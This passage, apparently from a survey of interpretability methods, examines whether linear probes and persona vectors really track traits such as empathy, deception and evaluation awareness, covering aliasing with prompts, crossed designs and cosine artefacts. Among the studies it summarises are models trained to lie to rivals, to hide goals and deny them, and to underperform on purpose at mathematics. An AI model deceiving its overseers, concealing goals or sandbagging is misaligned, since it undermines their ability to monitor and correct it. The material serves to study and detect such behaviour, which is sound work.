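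Probes for lying can lose much more. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. Training on more examples of the original type slightly lowered the average score on the others. A change of style can also lower scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on medical questions in textbook style lost 0.095 on average across three other styles.

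### A preference vector tested on new topics

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They looked for a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose to complete. They then used these choices to compute a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model chose more often. The labels come from the model's own choices rather than from a judge's ratings of how strongly a reply expresses a trait.

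The 6,000 tasks came from five sources and included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. They used another 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights and the last 1,000 for testing. They chose the layer and token on held-out data. They measured the test utilities in a separate run so that chance variation in one set of choices could not inflate the probe's score.

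The predictions correlated with the true utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. To test the probes on new topics, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics and left each out of training in turn. This lowered the correlations to 0.834 and 0.872. As a baseline, they trained another probe on a separate text-embedding model, which encodes what a task is about. It did worse, and the gap was wider on left-out topics. The original probes therefore did more than recognise kinds of task from their training data.

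Gilg and colleagues then tested whether other directions would work as well. To remove a direction from an activation, we subtract the direction multiplied by the activation's score on it. In the earlier three-number example, the reply at (4, 1, 5) scored 6.4 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing the direction leaves (0.16, 1, −0.12), which scores 0. The researchers removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations at layer 32, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction, and so on.

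Prediction on new tasks from familiar topics barely fell as directions were removed, but average prediction on 13 left-out topics collapsed after the first removal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds. For instance, if a model usually chose mathematics over harmful requests, a direction that separated those two kinds of task would predict many of its choices but would be little help in predicting which stories it preferred. With a random split, the first direction and its replacements would have looked nearly equal.

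The second direction failed on new topics but worked almost as well as the first on new personas. When Gilg and colleagues tried it under 20 persona prompts, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with each persona's preferences, compared with 0.58 for the first direction. A direction that passes a test that looks harder therefore still needs to be tested on the ones that look easier.

### Does the preference vector carry over to other personas?

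In their main persona test, Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six characters: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and an evil character. They measured each character's utilities separately, then applied the probe trained on the default Assistant to the activations under each persona prompt. A high correlation between the probe's predictions and a character's utilities could mean only that the character likes what the Assistant likes, so they compared it with the correlation between the character's utilities and the Assistant's.

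The probe beat this baseline for every character. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.243 with the evil character's utilities. This rules out a probe that only tracks the Assistant's preferences, though the predictions account for only about 6% of the variance. Probes trained on the other characters also beat the baseline, in all 42 combinations of training and test persona.

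The probes were still strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across the six characters, the probes' predictions correlated on average at 0.674 with the training persona's utilities, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas". The revised version says only that some preference information transfers, which fits these figures better.

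The probes barely transferred when Gilg and colleagues created a persona by further training instead of a prompt. They trained Qwen to be a sadist, and the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. The sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's utilities, despite reaching 0.71 on the sadist's own. However, they ran the prompted personas on Gemma, so the difference could also come from the model. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the Assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters made by further training, but these results use the layer that worked best for each character, which favours the probe.

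Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma's choices by adding the direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it on the other's. At layer 23, the chance that the model chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to 0.99 at the strongest positive one. A random direction had no effect. Under the six persona prompts, the Assistant's direction moved the average chance from about 0.05 to 0.95.

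The steering test was not completely held out. The researchers settled the range of strengths after seeing the results. They also chose the layer on 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on 150 others, but two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. The effect is too large for this overlap to explain. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering had almost no effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations during the choice left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged.

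### Do persona coordinates help probes transfer?

If probes fail on new datasets because they learn quirks of their training data, training them on fewer numbers per activation might help. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on just a few numbers per activation, its coordinates on a map of personas. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2-3B and repeated the tests on an 8B model.

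For deception, Mahadik and Skapars used eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist, and the default assistant. Each persona answered ten questions about withholding information, under two versions of its instructions. They turned the layer-14 activations into role vectors and principal components, as Lu and colleagues did. They then scored each activation from a deception dataset on the first three components, so the probe received three numbers per activation instead of thousands. They computed similar components for sycophancy from five flattering personas, five critical ones and the default.

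Mahadik and Skapars trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on another, using five deception datasets, including role-playing and a conversation game, and five sycophancy datasets. Most probes did better with persona coordinates than with full activations, especially where the full-activation probe had transferred poorly. But probes using persona coordinates often did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, and a few transfers that were already strong got weaker. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them, though persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters. A map built from both kinds of persona also helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

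Some of the gain may come from reduced overfitting rather than from personas. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, so a probe on thousands of numbers could easily fit their quirks, and reducing its input to three numbers would limit this whatever those numbers measured. Mahadik and Skapars therefore included random subspaces and PCA on the datasets themselves as controls. An advantage over these controls is better evidence for persona structure than an advantage over full activations. The test sets are also small. The smallest has 11 examples of each class, which gives an AUROC of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.11.

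Mahadik and Skapars also tried several families of deceptive personas before choosing these. If results on the ten datasets guided that choice, the datasets were no longer fully held out. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct personas in the model or the method used to build the axes.

### What a failed transfer means

A direction can seem to fail on new material when only the threshold is wrong. Suppose the four replies in the three-number example all score 4 points higher in a new setting, perhaps because they are more formal. The empathetic ones now score 10.4 and 10.0 and the cold ones 5.4 and 5.0. All four are above the old threshold of 3.7, so all count as empathetic and accuracy drops to 50%. The AUROC is still 1 because it depends only on the ranking. Moving the threshold to 7.7 restores perfect accuracy.

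*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that test whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven cases where positive examples were rarer than in training, accuracy was 23 points lower at the old threshold than at the best one. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. But accuracy makes the repair look better than it is. Only 13% to 29% of the examples were positive, so a threshold that rejected everything would have been right 71% to 87% of the time. The direction's AUROC, a modest 0.65 to 0.76, is better evidence that it still carried information.

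On new material, researchers should therefore report both the AUROC and the accuracy at the old threshold. A good AUROC isn't enough for a monitor that has to work without adjustment. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that the AUROC can stay the same while the scores shift and the threshold stops working.

A model may represent a property even when a probe fails to rank new examples by it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists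 and that training on a single kind of statement failed to find it.

This doesn't establish that the model has a common representation of truth, as the made-up experiment with ten prompts shows. A direction built from all five pairs had an AUROC of 0.96 even though the prompts had nothing in common, because the direction added up their separate traces. A probe trained on several kinds of lie could do the same. Leaving one kind of lie out of the joint training entirely, then trying the probe on it, would test for this.

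An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5. In another of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so they counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.72, so it tracked something related to truth, but in the opposite direction.

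### What a successful transfer means

A direction that works on new material responds to something that material shares with the examples it was built from, but the shared feature may be an artefact. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The direction is therefore not specific to geography. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template instead of deception.

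More held-out examples of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on trials where rival explanations predicted different results. For the lie probe in *Rift*, such trials would include lies told without the template and honest answers that use it.

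## Does the direction read the trait or the prompt?

Researchers usually get a model to show a trait by telling it to. Every example of the trait then comes with an instruction to show it, so a direction built from those examples could track either the trait or the instruction. Statisticians call this aliasing. When two factors always vary together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate their effects.

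### A two-by-two example

In this made-up example, only two numbers in each activation matter. Empathy adds 1 to the first number, and a warm, flowery prompt adds 3 to the second. The researcher writes warm prompts that ask for empathy and curt prompts that ask for coldness, which fills only two of the four possible cells:

| | Curt prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic reply | (1, 0), missing | (1, 3), observed |
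| Cold reply | (0, 0), observed | (0, 3), missing |

The difference of means is (1, 3), which has length 3.16, so the unit direction is (0.32, 0.95) and its cosine similarity with the empathy axis is only 0.32. If individual replies vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1, the direction still has an AUROC of 0.99 on new replies from the two observed cells. It also works on new questions and new wordings, as long as the prompts that ask for empathy are warm and the prompts that ask for coldness are curt.

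The missing cells, called the crossed cells, give the opposite result. Empathetic replies to curt prompts score 0.32 on average, and cold replies to warm prompts score 2.85. The AUROC between them is 0.04.

With equal numbers of replies from all four cells, style cancels out. The empathetic average is (1, 1.5), the cold average is (0, 1.5), and the difference is (1, 0), which is the empathy axis. This direction has an AUROC of 0.76 on all four cells, compared with 0.55 for the aliased direction. A researcher who saw only the two original cells would have wrongly preferred the aliased direction, because its AUROC on those cells is 0.99. A few crossed examples aren't enough to correct a difference of means. If they make up 10% of each group, the difference is (1, 2.4), and its cosine with the empathy axis rises only to 0.38.

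The persona-vector recipe uses a judge's ratings to filter out crossed examples, such as a compassionate reply to a cold prompt. This sharpens the contrast between the two groups. But if the model produces enough of these replies, researchers could keep them and label them by rating instead of by prompt.

Validation tests can have the same problem. Karny and colleagues checked their vectors on system prompts that another model wrote to express five levels of each trait, with five prompts per level. The persona scores rose with the level. However, a prompt written to express more empathy probably also contains more language about empathy, so this result doesn't show whether the scores track the trait or the wording.

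### What a prompt leaves behind

Averaging over the tokens of the reply doesn't exclude the prompt. A language model computes each token's activation partly from the tokens before it, so the instruction can affect the activation at every word of the reply. Prompts can also shape a direction in less direct ways, and each calls for a different control:

| Artefact | How it could enter the direction | Control |
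|---|---|---|
| Instruction words | Reply tokens carry traces of words such as "compassion" | Run the same reply through the model without its prompt |
| Having an instruction at all | One side has a special instruction and the other has none | Give the other side a neutral or irrelevant instruction of similar length |
| Length and style | Empathetic replies are longer or more informal | Match the replies on length and style, or cross style with the trait |
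| Refusals | The model refuses many requests to be evil and few to be kind | Remove refusals from both sides, and test the direction on unrelated refusals |
| The judge's filter | Only replies that fit the prompt and the judge's idea of the trait survive | Rebuild the direction from unfiltered replies, or with another judge |
| Chat format | The direction depends on the layout of a system prompt and a reply | Rebuild it from plain text |

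We can separate the effect of the prompt from that of the reply by running each reply through the model under both the empathetic and the cold prompts. Suppose empathetic replies score 6 on average under the empathetic prompts and 3 under the cold ones, while cold replies score 4 and 1. Changing the prompt then changes the score by 3 for either kind of reply, and changing the reply changes it by 2 under either kind of prompt. So the prompt accounts for three-fifths of the original gap of 5 between empathetic and cold replies under their own prompts.

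That part isn't necessarily an artefact. An instruction can change how the model is disposed to respond and also leave traces of its wording, and both effects would appear at the same reply tokens. The model would also have been unlikely to write the swapped replies under those prompts, and this mismatch could itself affect the activations.

The chat format is easier to rule out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had built their vectors from story-like descriptions of Alex, without any chat format. When they added these vectors to the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it still changed how strongly the model expressed all four traits. But the text they measured to build the vectors came after the descriptions, so the vectors could still carry traces of the descriptions' wording.

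Simple baselines can also help separate the trait from the prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses probes meant to detect whether a model can tell that it is being tested, and compares them with classifiers that see only the prompt's length or its special tokens. A probe that does no better than these classifiers gives little reason to think it detects awareness.

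### Crossing the prompt with the property

Evaluation awareness is a good subject for a crossed design because test questions tend to look like test questions. In benchmarks they have rigid formats such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are conversational. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two factors using Llama-3.1-8B. The matched cells held benchmark questions and real users' first messages to a chatbot. For the crossed cells, Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual test items, and had another model rewrite the users' messages as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation:

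| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Casual test items | Users' messages | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cells only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the matched cells got nearly every crossed example wrong because it had learned the benchmark format. Length can't explain the errors, since Devbunova had matched prompt lengths across the two training cells. Formality can't explain them either. When the users' messages were rewritten in an academic tone with their structure unchanged, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

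The probe trained on all four cells seems to have learned the real distinction, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both deployment cells came from the same collection of users' messages and neither evaluation cell did, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collection instead. Its 100% score on casual test items makes this more plausible, because those items are opening lines of dialogue, which give a model little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova describes these items as an approximation.

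Noël kept the task text identical and varied only the wording around it. He paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of presenting the task as ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. A component common to all the pairs accounted for 27.3% of the variance in the directions, while the evaluation wording accounted for 39.9% and the ordinary-use wording for 31.5%.

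These differences are large enough to change a study's conclusion. Earlier researchers had used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël measured the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5. Changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

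More wordings of the persona prompts would help with this, but more tasks wouldn't fix it. If five pairs of prompts agreed only as well as Noël's did, their average direction would have a cosine of roughly 0.87 with whatever they have in common, compared with 0.61 for one pair. But averaging removes only what differs between the pairs, so it keeps any style they all share.

### Truth or the expected answer?

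Truth probes have a similar problem when researchers train them only on situations where the model is supposed to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials to predict one is identical to a probe trained to predict the other. On rival trials, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and for the answer the game calls for must add up to 1.

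One model, Gemma-2-9B, had learned through rewards to lie to rivals and did so on every test trial. At the final layer, the probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

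The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including some labelled lies. The comparison therefore shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the expected answer. The probe could also have been reading a copy of the bit from the system prompt. In another version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. Copying would not easily explain that result, but no model lied reliably in this version.

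Even when two factors are aliased, a probe may track the right one. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. No one could have predicted from the ally trials which factor a probe would track.

The result can also change when researchers retrain the probe for each prompt. For 14 system prompts given to one Llama model, retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained under another prompt and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so much of the apparent change in the model came from retraining the probe.

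### Do deception probes detect lying?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used deception probe on two classes that differ only in the prompt. The model reads the same factual sentence as its own reply, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers drop the last five tokens, so a sentence can end before it is clear whether it is true. Because the replies are identical, any direction that separates the classes must come from the instruction, either through its wording or through an intention it produces in the model.

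In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this probe and one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on role-play, using honest text that looks deceptive. Both probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of examples in which the model was openly sarcastic, played a game that allows only wrong answers, or recited an actor's line, such as a student's false excuse for late homework. The rates were below 36% when the model spoke as an alien, paraphrased a lie or translated one. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised false alarms on 96% of replies and the instruction probe on only 4%.

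These tests cover only one of the crossed cells, text that looks deceptive but isn't. Without real lies in the same settings, we can't tell whether the probes fail to separate lies from text that only looks deceptive, or whether sarcasm and acting raise all scores. In the second case, a new threshold might help. The low rate for aliens is also only weak reassurance, because in the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood for the probe to detect. Still, a probe that flags nearly every recited line does not reliably detect intent to deceive.

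Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of instructions affects a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, different sets of facts, three layers and several choices of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

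They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive replies. The probe trained on the original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic, since they used the test results to choose the probes. But chance doesn't explain all of the gain, because the probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

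Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, reasoning that changing the instructions changes the kind of intent, while changing the facts changes only the content. They may be right, but a probe that detected only traces of the instructions would also depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the facts. A control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* makes this second explanation more plausible for probes of this kind. In that control, the model's replies gave no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie, yet probes could still separate honest from deceptive instructions.

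A better test of intent is whether each specialised probe works best on its own type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of the 16 types, using wording different from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight of the 16 types, compared with about three expected by chance. The probes therefore detect something specific to the type of deception. But the test replies also came from instructions to deceive in that way, so similar meanings in the training and test instructions could explain some of this result.

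Their hardest dataset uses questions from the MASK benchmark, in which a role often pressures the model to lie. The original probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.374, worse than chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favour protecting the company, and the probe flags its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

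### Traits that come from training

If a persona vector tracks only the prompt, it should fail when the trait comes from another source. Chen and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. According to Anthropic, they created datasets that changed a model's character without telling it to behave differently. One contained wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a model trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. Subtracting the persona vectors from the trained model's activations reduced these traits, though it also made the model less capable.

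Chen and colleagues also used the vectors before training to estimate how much each conversation in a large collection of real chats would strengthen a trait. They then trained models on the conversations with the highest estimates, on those with the lowest, and on a random selection. The highest group strengthened the trait more than the random one, and the lowest group usually had the opposite effect. This held even after a language model removed the conversations that openly showed the trait.

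This is strong evidence that the vectors do more than detect instruction words, because the trait didn't come from an instruction. But they might still be detecting a style rather than the trait. For example, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector. The vector might be responding to warmth or intimacy, and a model trained on such chats might become warmer, which could lead a judge to rate it as more sycophantic.

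The direction may also reflect general drift from fine-tuning. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a constant vector to a model's activations, which amounts to steering if that vector lies along a persona vector. But fine-tuning also moves activations in ways unrelated to the trait. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that probes could tell apart five models, each fine-tuned to hide a different concept, even when all five processed the same text. The probes may have detected a stable signature of each model instead of its concept. Behaviour can drift too. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, a judge rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned.

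To separate a trait from drift, researchers need models fine-tuned to have one trait without the others. Training on the wrong mathematics answers raised three traits at once, so researchers can't use the resulting model to tell whether the evil vector tracks evil in particular. A better test would use some datasets that raise only evil, others that raise only sycophancy, and harmless ones that change the activations just as much. If the vector tracks evil, activations should shift along it most in the models that became evil.

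Comparing whole activations is a much weaker test, because a large shared component can make two activations similar even when prompting and fine-tuning changed them in entirely different ways. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares a model prompted to have a personality with one fine-tuned to have it, and takes a cosine similarity above 0.90 as a sign that the two methods agree. But if both activations share a component of length 10, and the two methods add components of length 3 at right angles to it and to each other, the activations' cosine similarity is still 0.92. Comparing each activation's change from the unmodified model would avoid this problem.

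### The same denial from two models

A probe can't use the prompt or the style of the reply to detect a lie if two models give the same reply to the same prompt and only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Telling FIBS* with eight copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal, such as making up citations on AI safety questions, and to deny having it. They asked each copy about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about goals it didn't have, which it truthfully denied. They removed the models' written reasoning before running the probes.

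The researchers had trained the probes on about 153,000 other transcripts, in which the text itself shows whether the model's statement is false. On one denial that was a lie from one copy and true from another, the AUROC was 0.995. When the researchers compared true and false denials within each copy, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight copies, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which had learned to underperform at mathematics. They suspect that this copy didn't always believe it had the goal, because the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

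This reply to the prompt objection goes further than the fine-tuning experiments because a lie and an honest denial can have identical text. But every lie concerns a goal that the copy learned in training, and every honest denial concerns one that it didn't, so a probe could be responding to a familiar topic. One copy allows a partial check, because it had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with free users. The probe detected 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Familiarity with the topic alone wouldn't produce this difference. However, the researchers had also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour with free users, which would make the topic less prominent there.

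The result is also weaker evidence about single directions than about activations in general, because Hollinsworth and colleagues' main probe in this test is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. The probe did no better than a much simpler measure, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie when asked whether it answered truthfully. The median AUROC over the eight copies was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the simpler measure.

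To test a persona vector in a similar way, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to be kind and another to be cold, then run the same neutral reply through both without a system prompt. If the kind copy scored higher on the vector, the text's wording and style couldn't be the reason. A third copy, trained just as extensively on something unrelated, would show how much of the difference to expect from fine-tuning in general.

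## Can unrelated traits get similar directions?

Two models fine-tuned on unrelated traits may shift in similar directions because fine-tuning causes a general drift. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, and the way they compute trait directions can give unrelated traits a cosine of 0.5. They often take a value well above zero as a sign that the model treats the traits as related. Even 0.2 looks remarkable, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

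### Subtracting the same reference

Suppose we build an empathy direction by subtracting the average activation of some neutral replies from the average of empathetic replies, and an ambition direction by subtracting the same neutral average from the average of ambitious replies. Call the three averages e, n and a. Suppose also that they are unrelated, so each scatters independently around a common centre, with a variance of σ² in each of d dimensions. The centre cancels when we subtract, so we can measure all three from it. The dot product of the two differences is

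(e − n)·(a − n) = e·a − e·n − n·a + n·n

The first three terms average zero because each is a product of independent quantities. The last is the squared length of n, which averages dσ². Each difference combines two independent averages, so its squared length averages 2dσ². The expected cosine is therefore about dσ²/(2dσ²), or 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions, nearly every pair of unrelated traits would have a cosine within 0.03 of 0.5. If we took neutral minus ambitious instead, the cosine would be about −0.5, and the traits would look like opposites.

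The size of the effect depends on how far the neutral average is from the centre. If the neutral average is at distance r from the centre and the trait averages are at distance s, the expected cosine is r²/(r² + s²). This is 0.1 when the neutral average is a third as far from the centre as the trait averages, and 0.8 when it is twice as far.

The neutral average may be inaccurate because it comes from a small sample of replies. A larger sample reduces this error, and using separate neutral replies for each trait keeps the same error from entering both directions. But neutral replies may also differ from all in-character replies because the model isn't playing a character. That difference is real and won't shrink with more data, though it isn't specific to either trait.

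The persona-vector method gives each trait its own opposing prompts, so the traits don't share a neutral average. Studies of fine-tuning, however, often use a shared baseline, because they subtract the same original model from every fine-tuned copy.

### Centring on the average trait

Centring vectors on their own average, as Lu and colleagues did with their roles, pushes cosines the other way. Once we centre K vectors on their own average, they add up to zero, and so the squared length of their sum is zero too. That squared length consists of K squared lengths and K(K − 1) dot products between different vectors. If every centred vector has length L and the average cosine is c, then

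KL² + K(K − 1)L²c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

This value, −1/(K − 1) for K traits, is −0.043 for 24 traits and negligible for several hundred roles. For three traits it is −0.5, whatever the traits are. Suppose the directions for kindness, warmth and compassion have equal lengths, and each pair has a cosine of 0.9. After centring, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so three near-synonyms look like opposites. The cosine of a centred pair should therefore be compared with −1/(K − 1) rather than zero.

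### Activations that crowd together

Activations in many language models point in roughly the same direction whatever the text. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured it by averaging the cosines among 2,000 randomly chosen vectors from each of seven models, before and after whitening. These are five of their results:

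| Model | Average cosine before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 |

Whitening subtracts the average vector, divides the score on each principal component by that component's standard deviation, and rotates the result back to the original axes. In matrix form, it multiplies the centred vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. Every direction then has the same variance. Ono and colleagues estimated Σ from up to 100,000 samples of text or vocabulary, and added a small constant to each variance so that directions with almost no variance would not be magnified too much.

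Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average cosine between random pairs of activations was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.62 in Qwen-3-8B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B.

This affects a difference of means less than a whole activation, because subtracting removes the part common to all activations, but it doesn't remove the uneven variance across dimensions. If one dimension out of 4,096 had half of the total variance, the cosine between two unrelated differences would typically be about 0.34 in absolute value, and equally likely to be positive or negative.

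Whitening often makes cosines more meaningful. In GPT-2, it raised the correlation between cosines and human ratings of how related two words are from 0.263 to 0.620, but it lowered BERT's correlation on a sentence-similarity test from 0.633 to 0.578. Ono and colleagues then gave all seven models ten standard tests of bias in word associations, such as whether flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are. Of the 70 results, 12 were significant only before whitening and 10 only after it. Uneven variance had therefore hidden about as many associations as it had created.

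### The choice of traits

A list of traits can also include near-duplicates. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compared trait vectors from three lists across three model families. Two lists came from personality psychology, OCEAN (five broad traits such as extraversion and neuroticism) and the Myers-Briggs types (MBTI). Their vectors had an effective rank of 97% to 99% of the maximum, compared with 85% for the third list, an ad hoc collection of traits. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the list, not on the model.

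Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the available dimensions, and it reaches 100% when they are all at right angles to each other. It can stay high even when the vectors overlap. Five vectors with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair have an effective rank of 97% under one common formula, which uses the singular values of the set, and 86% under a variant that squares them. The percentages are therefore better for comparing lists than for judging how similar any two traits are.

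The paper also removed the overlap by Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, which takes the vectors in order and subtracts from each one its components along the earlier ones. This made the vectors perpendicular, but steering with them had almost the same effect on the model's behaviour as before. So overlap between two trait vectors doesn't by itself predict that steering one trait will affect the other, and removing the overlap doesn't guarantee that the traits can be controlled independently.

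### Twenty-four fine-tuned models

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model towards one trait changes its other traits. In an appendix, they looked for the same relationships in activations. They ran 50 neutral prompts through Qwen3-8B-Base and 24 copies of it, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. Each trait's direction was the average change from the original model's activations at layer 31.

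All 276 pairs of the 24 directions had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. This was surprising because some of the traits seemed to be opposites in behaviour. Hunter and colleagues had used factor analysis, which groups traits that rise and fall together across models, and found pairs such as caring about humans and acquiring resources at opposite ends of a factor.

Most of the agreement came from a single axis common to all 24 directions, which accounted for 52% of each direction's norm. If that means 52% of its length, the axis adds 0.52², or 0.27, to every cosine. If it means 52% of the squared length, the axis adds 0.52. Even with the smaller amount, if the remaining parts of two directions have a cosine of −0.3, the total cosine is still positive. Those parts make up 73% of the squared length, so the total is 0.27 − 0.73 × 0.3, or 0.05. Some traits could therefore have been moderately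 opposed even though no cosines were negative.

Hunter and colleagues then removed the shared axis and compared the predicted opposites with random pairs. Random pairs are the right baseline because removing the average direction of 24 traits leaves even unrelated traits slightly opposed. The predicted opposites were no more opposed than the random pairs (permutation p = 0.68). Of six factors in the behavioural data, only the empathy factor reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Two earlier layers gave consistent results.

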